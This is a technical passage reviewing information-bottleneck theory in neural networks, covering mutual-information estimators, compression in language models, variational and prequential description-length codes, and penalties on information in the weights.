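Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a quantity that is finite, depends on the weights and describes a network close to those used in practice. They added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement. This noise is part of the network's computation because the next layer receives the noisy output, whereas Saxe and colleagues added noise only for measurement.

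Small amounts of noise had little effect. In four-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the average number of validation errors was 50 without noise, 50 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 51 at 0.1. It rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5. At the low noise levels, the internal activations also remained similar to those of the noiseless network.

In such a network, I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of activations that remain distinguishable despite the noise. If the unit in the table above had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, it would carry about 2 bits at w = 0.1 and w = 0.5. The information would fall slightly at w = 2, and to about 1 bit at w = 5, because the activations move closer together. At w = 5, the gap between the activations for 1 and 3 is far smaller than the noise's standard deviation.

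Goldfeld and colleagues found that I(X;T) fell during training in some noisy networks but not in others. In both cases its changes followed the clustering of the activations, and when it fell, it did so because activations for inputs of the same class had moved closer together. They also found this clustering in deterministic networks, even though the exact mutual information cannot fall there. The binned estimates from earlier work measured this clustering. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which is otherwise sympathetic to the bottleneck theory, accepts the clustering explanation.

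Adding noise makes the mutual information meaningful but still hard to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the number of samples any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For one of their plots, the worst-case bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8, but they used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the estimate. The mutual information also depends on the noise level, since more noise merges more clusters. Another fix, Achille and Soatto's effective information, adds the noise to the weights, and the task determines how much.

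A third option is to make the network itself coarse, for example by limiting each unit to 256 output values. Two inputs with the same output then really are indistinguishable to the next layer, and I(X;T) is the entropy of a finite set of outputs, which a computer can calculate exactly. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks*, trained networks of this type and found a fitting phase in every layer and compression in the output layer in all experiments. Compression in the hidden layers depended on the type of unit. So the compression in the original experiment need not be an artefact of measurement, but Saxe and colleagues were right that some networks do not show it.

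Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviews this literature and concludes that the compression in information planes is often geometric. On this reading, an information plane for a deterministic network shows how activations spread out and draw together. This makes the plots more useful in one respect, because simple decision rules and resistance to noise depend on distances between activations, which true mutual information ignores. An estimate that responds to distances can therefore detect these properties, which Amjad and Geiger found missing. However, the estimate also depends on the scale of the activations and the width of the bins, and a fall in it does not mean that the network has lost information.

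### Compression in language models

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) apply the bottleneck theory to large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They argue that most of pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, is a slow compression of the training data. Bins for each unit would take too much memory at this scale, so they use the soft-entropy estimator instead.

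1. Rescale each activation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Pick 100 reference points at random on the sphere of possible directions.
3. Divide each activation among the reference points, giving larger shares to points in similar directions.
4. Average the shares over all the activations in a layer and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each group of activations with the same label, such as the same current token, and subtract the average entropy within groups from the overall entropy.

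The estimator then divides by the largest possible entropy and averages over layers to give a number between 0 and 1. Before this division, a layer's result equals the mutual information between the label and a reference point drawn at random according to the shares. The method therefore also gets a finite value by adding noise. The noise is heavy, since a choice among 100 points can convey at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Among the finished models that Conklin and colleagues compared, the highest value for single tokens was 0.15, or about 1 bit per layer.

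The labels are also a simplification. A language model's input is all the text so far, but most long contexts occur only once in any sample, so it is impossible to estimate how the activations vary within a context. Conklin and colleagues instead label each activation with an n-gram, a short run of tokens. For the input X, the label is the current token alone or with up to three tokens before it. For the output Y, it is the same number of following tokens. They estimated both quantities from 10,000 samples of C4, a broad crawl of the web.

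The main results come from OLMo2, a family of models whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the input and the output (the tokens that follow) rose at first, then information about the input fell as the prediction loss began to level off. Information about the output was maintained during this second phase when the labels were single tokens, but fell when they were three or four tokens long. The pattern was similar with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with two other datasets. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but in the 1-billion-parameter model the information rose and then oscillated, with little compression.

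Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. But in the Pythia family, they found that the model with 1.4 billion parameters did compress, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. The researchers suggest that the larger model had seen too little data, since Pythia's training set was about 7% the size of OLMo2's. The amount of training relative to model size may therefore matter more than size alone.

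### How close the models are to optimal

The claim that language models become "optimally compressed" depends on what counts as optimal. Conklin and colleagues use the line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) as the optimum, where Z denotes the activations, and score each model by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which equals 1 on the line. They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true information bottleneck frontier, which they could not compute for the larger vocabularies.

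The difference can be large when the input leaves the label uncertain, as text does with the next token. In the four-input example with a noisy label, a representation that keeps both digits has 2 bits about the input and 0.64 bits about the label. All four inputs have different label probabilities, so no representation can keep all the label information with fewer bits. This representation is therefore optimal, but its ratio of label information to input information is only 0.32. A rising ratio means that a smaller share of the model's measured information is irrelevant to prediction, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from the best achievable trade-off.

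The data processing inequality guarantees that the line is an upper limit only if the activation depends on the output solely through X. This condition holds when X is the full context, but it can fail when X is a short label, such as the last token or the last few, because the activation also depends on earlier text that may help predict what follows. Some of the four-token estimates do appear above the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

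They also correlated information measures from 47 finished models with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The correlation was 0.52 for the ratio, −0.38 for information about the input alone, and close to zero for information about the output alone. Preference information, which measures how well the activations separate responses that human raters preferred from those they rejected, had the strongest correlation, at 0.76.

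These correlations suggest that the estimator measures something related to model quality. They do not show that compression improves a model, since models that differ in compression also differ in data, size and training methods. Conklin and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the preference result. The preferred responses in their dataset were often also more correct or relevant, so the measure may partly reflect whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

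### What late layers and outputs still reveal

If training makes a model discard irrelevant information, such information should be hard to find near the output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, looked for it in three models that accept images and text and have 7 to 11 billion parameters. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a particular object. A representation compressed for this question alone would need to hold little more than the yes or no.

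They then trained probes, small and mostly linear classifiers, to recover other facts about the image. Some probes used the activations of the hidden layers, and others used only the highest logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on synthetic scenes of simple coloured objects. Chance accuracy is 12% for colour and 50% for size, and the baseline error for the number of background objects is 2.00.

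| What the probe used | Colour of the target | Size of the target | Error in number of background objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| As many top logits as the model has layers | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

Probes can recover almost nothing about colour from the two logits for "yes" and "no", but they can recover about as much from a few dozen logits as from the best hidden layer. The question sometimes mentions the colour, which makes it less surprising that the model retains it, but the probes also recovered properties of the target that the question did not mention, though less accurately. Many commercial services show users the top 20 logits, and when Fedzechkina and colleagues limited the probes to these, colour accuracy for this model was still 37% to 48%.

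The two papers measure different things, which is how one can find that models forget and the other that they retain a great deal. Conklin and colleagues follow text models through training and use 100 random reference points to measure how far activations with different labels point in different directions overall. Fedzechkina and colleagues take finished models and test whether a probe, a classifier trained for the purpose, can find one particular fact. A small but consistent difference in the activations may barely change the shares of the random reference points and still be enough for a probe. The one-unit example shows the same effect at w = 0.1, where the inputs 1 and 3 fall into the same one of four bins but a threshold at 0.2 separates them.

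They also differ in what counts as relevant. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a general-purpose model has to be ready for follow-up questions, so an object's colour may be irrelevant to the current answer but useful for the next. Keeping the colour is a failure of compression only if a single yes-or-no question is the whole task. A successful probe also does not show that the model used the information to reach its answer.

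Probes and soft-entropy estimates can show that information is present, but not that it is gone. A probe may fail because it is too weak. By the data processing inequality, a layer's soft-entropy value can't exceed the true mutual information in the sample, so it can fall while the true value stays the same. The OLMo2 evidence therefore supports the claim that activations become less spread out by input token as training goes on, but not that the model has forgotten the tokens. Training probes to recover earlier tokens from the same OLMo2 checkpoints would be a more direct test. If their accuracy fell during the compression phase, that would be better evidence of forgetting. If it stayed the same, the compression would be purely geometric.

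## Variational bounds and description length

An upper bound on mutual information could show that a layer has lost information, which binned and soft-entropy estimates cannot do. Training could also lower the bound. Variational methods give such a bound for activations, and the same algebra gives one for weights.

### An upper bound from a freely chosen distribution

Suppose a layer adds noise to its output, so that each input x gives a distribution p(z|x) over activations. I(X;Z) is then the average KL divergence between p(z|x) and the overall distribution p(z). The first is easy to compute, because the network's designer chose the form of the noise. The second is an average over every input that could occur, which nobody can compute for photographs. The variational method replaces p(z) with a distribution r(z) that the researcher chooses freely:

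$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_x\,KL\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) &= \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z|x)}{p(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}\right]\\ &= I(X;Z) + KL\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \;\ge\; I(X;Z)\end{aligned}$$

The bound exceeds the true value by KL(p(z)‖r(z)), the average number of extra bits needed to code the activations with a code built for r instead of p(z). This gap is zero only when r equals p(z). In the four-input example, if the representation keeps the whole input, the mismatched code with codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits gives a bound of 2.25 bits, 0.25 above the true value. In a real network the gap is usually unknown, since computing it would require p(z).

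### Penalising bits in the activations

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used this bound to train deep networks on the information bottleneck objective. A network called the encoder maps each input to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each unit of a layer. The activation is z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. A second network, the decoder, turns z into label probabilities q(y|z). The loss over N training examples is

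$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[-\log q(y_n|z_n)\big] + \beta\,KL\big(p(z|x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on H(Y|Z) because no decoder can code the labels in fewer bits on average. Alemi and colleagues chose r to be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every unit. A unit that outputs this noise for every input adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty grows if the mean moves away from 0 for some inputs or the noise narrows. The noise keeps the penalty finite and gives it a useful gradient, which removes one of the two defects that Amjad and Geiger found in the exact objective.

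On MNIST, a network with 256 such units and β = 0.001 misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% for one trained with dropout. That is 25 fewer errors than the ordinary network made on the 10,000 test images, and another team had already reached 1.17% by penalising overconfident predictions. The best values of β gave a bound of roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. The error rose sharply above β = 0.01, as the information fell below log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the amount needed to tell ten digits apart.

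For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a new classifier on the 1,536 numbers in the second-to-last layer of an existing network. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, it reached 80.12% accuracy and the bound was about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty, accuracy was 78.87% and the bound exceeded 10,000 bits. The existing network's final layer was slightly more accurate than both, at 80.4%.

These figures are values of the bound, and much of them may be the gap between the bound and the true mutual information. For a set of 1.28 million equally likely images, about the size of ImageNet's training set, the true mutual information cannot exceed log₂ of that number, or about 20 bits, so at least 25 of the 45 bits would be gap. That limit does not apply over all possible photographs, where the size of the gap is unknown.

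Alemi and colleagues also made small changes to images, computed to make the networks answer "soccer ball". This worked on every image against the ordinary networks and on 17 of 30 images against the bottleneck network, which still mislabelled the other 13. The penalty on information can't fully explain this resistance, because networks of the same design resisted such attacks on MNIST even with β close to zero.

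*Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) uses the same loss with a different kind of noise. It multiplies each unit's output f(x) by a random factor ε whose logarithm is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x). The network computes α separately for each input, so it can add more noise where an image contains irrelevant detail. Ordinary dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, is a special case with a different distribution for ε.

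For ReLU units, Achille and Soatto used an r that is uniform in the logarithm of the activation, with some extra probability at zero. The penalty for a unit with a nonzero output is then −log α(x) plus a constant, so halving α adds one bit to the penalty. Multiplying the activations by ten does not change the penalty, unlike in Saxe and colleagues' linear unit. But a distribution that is uniform over all logarithms has no finite total, so the constant is arbitrary and the penalty measures only changes in information, not an absolute number of bits. For softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, they used a log-normal r, which avoids this problem.

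To test whether the penalty removes nuisances, they pasted MNIST digits over CIFAR-10 images and trained a network to classify the image underneath. They then trained a second network to identify the digit from the first network's noisy activations. As β rose, the second network made more errors, while the first classified the images more accurately. The digit might still have been readable from the activations before the noise was applied. On ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10, Information Dropout matched or outperformed standard dropout, with the clearest advantage in small networks.

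If the units are independent under r, minimising the bound also pushes them towards independence in the trained network, because the smallest possible gap is then their total correlation. This is the KL divergence between the units' joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions. Achille and Soatto propose independence between units as a definition of "disentangled" representations.

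### Sending the labels with noisy weights

The derivation also holds when the training set D replaces the input and the weights w replace the activation. Training produces a posterior Q over weights, and the researcher fixes a prior P before seeing the data. The average of KL(Q‖P) over training sets is then an upper bound on I(w;D). Achille and Soatto's loss for weights multiplies KL(Q‖P) by β, and PAC-Bayes theorems use the same divergence to bound test error.

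Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, arrived at the same divergence by considering how to send labels. A sender and a receiver both have the training inputs and have agreed on an architecture, but only the sender has the labels. The sender trains the network, sends its weights, and then sends the labels using a code based on the network's predictions. In the paper, the outputs were numbers, so the sender transmitted the network's errors. The same method works for class labels, with cross-entropy as the code length. A closer fit shortens the code for the labels but may require more bits for the weights.

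Sending every weight to the same high precision wastes bits, because many weights can change considerably with little effect on the predictions. Hinton and van Camp therefore trained a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, with a wide distribution for a weight that tolerates a lot of noise. They used the bits-back argument to show that noisy weights take few bits to send. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this argument to work by Wallace in 1990.

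1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q. If t is the spacing between possible values, this uses up −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) random bits.
2. The sender transmits w in a code built for P, which takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits.
3. The sender transmits the labels, using the network with weights w.
4. The receiver now has the whole training set, runs the same training algorithm and obtains Q. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 1.

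Those random bits could be a message that the sender wanted to transmit anyway, such as a compressed file, so they count as a refund. The spacing t cancels, and the net cost of the weights is log₂(Q(w)/P(w)), which averages to KL(Q‖P). The expected cost of sending the labels is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(y_i|x_i,w)\Big] + KL(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The code length is the usual training loss, summed over the examples, plus the KL divergence between Q and P. If the task does not need a weight, Q can equal P for that weight, which then adds nothing to the KL divergence, so a network with millions of parameters can still have a short code.

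For example, a single weight might have a Gaussian P with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian Q with mean 1. With values spaced 0.001 apart, the average numbers of bits are as follows.

| Standard deviation of Q | Bits sent | Bits refunded | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.19 | 11.01 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 12.06 | 10.01 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 12.02 | 8.69 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 12.01 | 7.69 | 4.32 |

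Halving Q's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.05 hardly changes the number of bits sent, but it reduces the number of bits recovered by one, so the net description length grows by almost one bit. In general the increase is 1 − 0.54σ² bits, where σ is the standard deviation before halving, so it is smaller when Q is nearly as wide as P. Making a weight twice as precise is therefore worthwhile only if it shortens the code for the labels by about one bit.

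Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected loss exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later extended the approach to most architectures by estimating the loss from random samples.

The KL divergence can be large even when the weights carry no information about the training set. In the toy machine with four one-bit cells, I(w;D) is 0 when every training set has the same labels. But if the sender and receiver chose a P that makes all 16 possible tables equally likely, sending the table takes 4 bits. If P puts all its probability on the right table, sending it needs no bits. The 4-bit gap between the KL divergence and I(w;D) therefore comes entirely from the choice of P.

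### Variational and prequential codes compared

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the length of these codes in practice. They first trained a network on MNIST with the variational loss and random labels. The KL term fell to almost zero, and the labels took as many bits to encode as they would without a network. Zhang and colleagues' networks did store random labels in their weights, but this doesn't shorten the code if the sender must then transmit the weights. With the true labels, the total code was much shorter than it would be without a network, and the weights accounted for about half of its length.

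They then compared the variational code with a prequential code, which never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first few labels without using a network. The sender and receiver then train the same network on those labels, starting from the same random seed, and the sender uses it to code the next block. After each block, both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the total roughly doubles each time. For CIFAR-10, the retraining points were 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 images. A network that generalises well from few examples gives a short code, because the sender codes each block with a network that has not yet been trained on that block's labels.

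| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
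| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The two rows for networks sent weight by weight come from other teams' results and leave out the bits needed to encode the labels. For the variational code, Blier and Ollivier also give a second set of figures: 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With either set, the prequential code is five to six times shorter than the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10.

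Switching between models corrects a weakness of the prequential code. A large network trained on very few images can predict worse than a uniform guess, and the extra bits this adds early on stay in the total. The best CIFAR-10 network needed about 5,000 images before its running total fell below the number of bits needed without a network. Using the best of several models for each block reduced the final total by almost a quarter.

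The variational code takes 89,000 bits for the CIFAR-10 labels, but a much shorter code exists for the same labels, so this figure does not show how complex a good solution has to be. A variational code may be long because the code is poor rather than because the network is complex. However, the two codes' best results came from different networks, with the variational code working best on small networks and the prequential code on much deeper ones.

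Blier and Ollivier left open why the variational code was longer than the prequential one. The variational code length equals the length of an ideal Bayesian code plus KL(Q‖Q*), where Q* is the exact Bayesian posterior obtained by updating the prior P on the training data. The KL term may be large because training fails to find the best Q of the permitted form, or because even the best Q is far from Q*, since the usual choice makes all weights independent Gaussians. The ideal Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. Blier and Ollivier thought the choice of P was a less likely cause, as several Gaussian priors gave similar results.

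In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that training can fail to find a short description even when one exists. They gave transformers a more flexible code, in which P is an adjustable mixture of Gaussians, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits to encode. The task was parity, or deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. When trained from random weights on the variational loss, the model fitted all the training strings, but its KL term was 2.8 million bits. Starting from hand-constructed weights gave a perfect fit with a KL term of about 870 bits.

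So the code could express a very short solution, but training from random weights did not find it. In a smaller network with the same problem, the mixture had collapsed into a single broad hump, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. But the two parity models compute different functions. On strings longer than those in training, the hand-built model was always right and the trained one scored 60.4%. Some of the 2.8 million bits may therefore describe real complexity in the function the trained model learned.

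### What the prequential code measures

Blier and Ollivier suggest estimating the information in the weights indirectly, by subtracting the final network's loss on the training labels from the prequential code length. The prequential length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels when the receiver has no trained network, and the loss is the number needed if the receiver already has it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies both variational and prequential codes to probes, so that the measure includes a probe's complexity as well as its errors.

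Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the regret. They prove that on average it is at least the information the weights carry about the training labels, given the training inputs. The proof assumes that the trained network assigns its training labels at least as high a probability as someone could infer from the inputs, the weights and knowledge of the training procedure. They acknowledge that they cannot check this assumption directly.

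The theorem reveals little about learning on a dataset like CIFAR-10, where the image almost determines the label. The weights have almost no uncertainty about the labels left to remove, so the theorem's information term is close to zero whatever the network has learned. Nearly all the regret comes from poor predictions made while the network is still learning, so it can be large even for a simple rule if the network needs many examples to learn it.

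In experiments with 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.08 for an estimate of the information in the weights based on a Gaussian approximation. But some of the regret's advantage comes from how it is calculated. It adds up losses on labels the network had not yet trained on and subtracts the loss on labels it had trained on, which is already close to measuring the generalisation gap.

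## Information in the weights and the threshold for memorising labels

Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send a set of labels with the help of a network. Achille and Soatto added a penalty to the training loss for each bit of information the weights hold about the training set, and calculated how large that penalty must be before memorising random labels no longer lowers the total loss.

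### The weights as a random outcome of training

A researcher who repeats training with a new sample of data and a new random seed gets different weights. Achille and Soatto therefore treat the trained weights w as a random variable whose distribution q(w|D) depends on the training set D. Averaging over all the training sets that might have occurred gives an overall distribution q(w), and the information in the weights is

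$$I(w;D) = \mathbb{E}_D\,KL\big(q(w|D)\,\|\,q(w)\big)$$

Information in the weights has the same degeneracy as information in the activations. With a fixed seed, training is deterministic, and two different training sets will almost always give weights that differ at least slightly. The exact I(w;D) then equals the entropy of the training set, whether the network has learned a simple rule or memorised every label. I(w;D) is informative only if the weights are noisy enough to blur small differences, so Achille and Soatto add noise to them during training.

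### Four terms in the training loss

Achille and Soatto split a network's expected cross-entropy on the training set into four terms to find out what the network gains by storing labels. They write θ for whatever determines the distribution of the data, bold **x** and **y** for all the training inputs and labels, p for true probabilities and q for the probabilities the network outputs.

$$H_{p,q}(\mathbf y|\mathbf x,w) = \text{intrinsic error} + \text{sufficiency} + \text{efficiency} - \text{overfitting}$$

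- The intrinsic error, H(**y**|**x**,θ), is the uncertainty about the labels that remains even for someone who knows the data distribution perfectly.
- The sufficiency term, I(θ;**y**|**x**,w), is what the labels reveal about the data distribution that the weights have failed to capture.
- The efficiency term is the average KL divergence between the best possible predictions from **x** and w and the network's actual outputs. It is the loss from making poor use of what the weights contain.
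- The overfitting term, I(**y**;w|**x**,θ), is what the weights reveal about the training labels beyond what the data distribution implies.

The derivation starts by writing cross-entropy as the entropy H(**y**|**x**,w) plus the KL divergence, which is the extra code length from using the wrong probabilities. H(**y**|**x**,w) equals H(**y**|**x**,w,θ) plus the sufficiency term, and H(**y**|**x**,θ) equals H(**y**|**x**,w,θ) plus the overfitting term. Subtracting the second equation from the first and adding the KL divergence gives the formula.

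All four quantities are non-negative, and only the overfitting term is subtracted. Training can't change the intrinsic error. It can lower the sufficiency and efficiency terms by learning more about the data distribution and using that information better, which also helps on new data. Training can lower the loss just as effectively by raising the overfitting term, but this only stores information about particular training labels.

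Suppose a training set has six examples. Four have the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a rule fixes their labels. The rule is equally likely to be "the first digit" or "the opposite of the first digit", so θ has 1 bit of entropy. The other two have blurred inputs and labels chosen by fair coin flips. The table gives the terms in bits for three networks.

| What the weights store | Intrinsic error | Sufficiency | Efficiency | Overfitting | Cross-entropy | I(w;D) |
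|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The rule | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The rule and both coin flips | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first network gives every label a probability of 1/2. It wastes 3 bits because it treats the four labels that follow the rule as unrelated. The third network has the lowest cross-entropy, but its 2 extra bits don't help with any new input.

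### A price for each bit

Adding the overfitting term back to the loss would cancel the reward for memorising. But computing it requires θ, and Achille and Soatto consider even an approximation at least as difficult as fitting the model. They therefore penalise I(w;D), which is never smaller:

$$\mathcal{L} = H_{p,q}(\mathbf y|\mathbf x,w) + \beta\, I(w;D)$$

This objective has the form of the information bottleneck, applied to weights and a training set. It becomes the variational code length that Hinton and van Camp minimised when β = 1 and a KL divergence replaces I(w;D).

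The penalised loss is 6 for the toy network that stores nothing, 2 + β for the one that stores only the rule, and 3β for the one that also memorises the coin flips. Memorising is therefore best when β is below 1, the rule alone is best between 1 and 4, and storing nothing is best above 4. Storing a coin flip takes 1 bit and lowers the cross-entropy by 1 bit, so it reduces the penalised loss only when β is below 1. Storing the rule also takes 1 bit but lowers the cross-entropy by 4. With a thousand clear examples, the rule would still take 1 bit but would lower the cross-entropy by a thousand, so the network would learn without memorising over a much wider range of β. Achille and Soatto make the more general point that learning the data distribution never requires more than H(θ), whereas the information needed to memorise noisy labels grows in proportion to the number of examples.

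With completely random labels, there is no rule to learn. If there are ten classes, guessing a label gives a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Storing the label in the weights removes that cross-entropy but adds 2.30 nats to I(w;D). For 10,000 examples, both amounts are about 23,000 nats, or 33,000 bits. Memorising all the labels therefore changes the penalised loss by 23,000 × (β − 1) nats, which lowers the loss only when β is below 1. The number of examples affects the size of this change but not its sign, and the architecture does not enter the calculation.

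The threshold is 1 when the cross-entropy is summed over the training set. Most software averages it over the N examples instead, which makes the threshold 1/N.

The calculation also assumes that the network is large enough to fit the labels. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (the 2018 jamming paper) describes experiments in which fully connected networks could fit random labels once the number of weights reached a certain proportion of the number of examples, whatever their depth. A network well below that size will underfit at any β. Finally, the calculation assumes that the weights can store labels without storing anything else. A real network has to tell the images apart to recall their labels, so it may also store something about the images. If each label takes c nats to store, the threshold value of β is 2.30/c, which is below 1 whenever c exceeds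 2.30.

### The penalty used in practice

Nobody can compute the overall distribution q(w), so Achille and Soatto replace it with a fixed prior P, which gives an upper bound on I(w;D) provided that P is a genuine probability distribution. They multiply each weight's learned value by random noise whose logarithm is Gaussian with variance α, chosen so that the noise averages 1. For P, they take a distribution that is uniform in the logarithm of the weight's size. The penalty is then

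$$\tilde I(w;D) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln \alpha_i + C$$

Halving the standard deviation of a weight's log noise adds one bit, much as halving a weight's noise did in Hinton and van Camp's code. The size of the weight doesn't matter, since the noise is proportional to it. Training adjusts both the weights and their noise levels, so it can reduce the number of bits by making weights noisier where this does little harm to the predictions.

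### Tests on CIFAR-10

Achille and Soatto first trained the small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, varying β and the number of examples. They used large batches of 500 to reduce the noise from stochastic gradient descent, and no other regularisation. Near β = 1, the network went from fitting nearly all the labels to fitting almost none, for training sets of various sizes. The plotted boundary is partly interpolated between the runs.

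To check whether the architecture matters, they trained three networks on 10,000 randomly labelled images at values of β from 0.01 to 100. The networks were the small AlexNet, All-CNN (built entirely from convolutions) and a ResNet, which has skip connections. All three switched sharply from complete overfitting to underfitting at similar values of β, somewhat below 1, though the ResNet's transition was close to 1.

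In another test they fixed β at 0.1, low enough for the small AlexNet to memorise, and randomised a growing share of the labels of 30,000 images. The measured information rose with that share. With completely random labels it was about 3 nats per example higher than with the real ones, compared with the 2.30 nats in a label. At 3 nats per label, the penalty for memorising would equal the reduction in loss at β ≈ 0.77, which fits a transition somewhat below 1. This is only a rough check, because the 3 nats were measured at a single low value of β, where information in the weights is only weakly penalised.

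The information in the activations does not always rise with the information in the weights. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compares networks trained on clean and noisy labels, using a measure of how much one representation reveals about another. Label noise made the activations less informative in networks large enough to fit the wrong labels, but more informative in smaller networks.

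With real labels, Achille and Soatto found a large range of β above 1 in which the small AlexNet fitted the data without much overfitting, as in the toy example. They then compared two ways of making All-CNN more complex. Adding filters to each layer, with an ordinary penalty on large weights, lowered the test error until it levelled off. Lowering β produced the textbook U-shaped curve, with high test error at both low and high complexity. They took this as evidence that information in the weights is a better measure of complexity than the number of weights.

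The comparison is suggestive, but both halves of it have other explanations. Varying the strength of almost any regulariser can be expected to produce a U-shaped curve, so the curve does not show that information is the relevant quantity. The plateau is not universal either. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* that as the number of parameters grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp peak where the network could just fit the training set, and then declined slowly. The peak disappeared when they stopped training early. So parameter count can be related to overfitting, although the relation reverses past the peak.

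Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, had already tried a nearly identical loss at β = 1, with Gaussian noise in place of log-normal noise. They aimed to delete weights, since a network can do without any weight whose noise grows without limit. When they trained on random labels, the method deleted every weight and the network made the same prediction for every input. A network that had already memorised the labels could retain them, but its penalised loss was worse than that of the network with no weights. The β = 1 calculation describes the best available solution, which training does not necessarily find.

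### An arbitrary constant in the count

As in Information Dropout, the constant C in the penalty is arbitrary because P is uniform over all logarithms and so has no finite total, which makes it an improper prior. Achille and Soatto set C to zero, which gives a negative amount of information to any weight whose log noise has a variance above 1. Mutual information cannot be negative.

A natural fix is to restrict the logarithm of the weight to a finite range. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) uses a prior of this type, and Achille and Soatto mention it as a principled way to set the constant. But the computed information then depends heavily on the range. Doubling the range's width adds exactly 1 bit per weight, or about 1.4 million bits for the small AlexNet, which is roughly forty times the information in 10,000 random labels.

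The usual justification for methods like Molchanov and colleagues' is that training approximates the exact Bayesian posterior. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) prove in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that this posterior generally does not exist for standard networks with the improper prior these methods use. The prior puts infinite mass on values near zero, and the data cannot cancel it, because a network with one weight at zero still gives the observed labels some probability.

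Restricting the range doesn't help much either. Hron and colleagues widened the range at both ends in a model with one weight and one observation. The posterior mean went to zero, to any chosen positive number or to infinity, depending on how fast each end moved. They conclude that the method is best understood as ordinary training plus a penalty that favours small, noisy weights. Without the Bayesian justification, β = 1 is no more correct than any other strength for that penalty.

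Part of this criticism does not apply to Achille and Soatto. They define q(w|D) as whatever distribution their training produces, so they do not claim to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The constant also cancels in any comparison between two runs of the same network, so it affects neither the location of the transition nor the increase of 3 nats per example.

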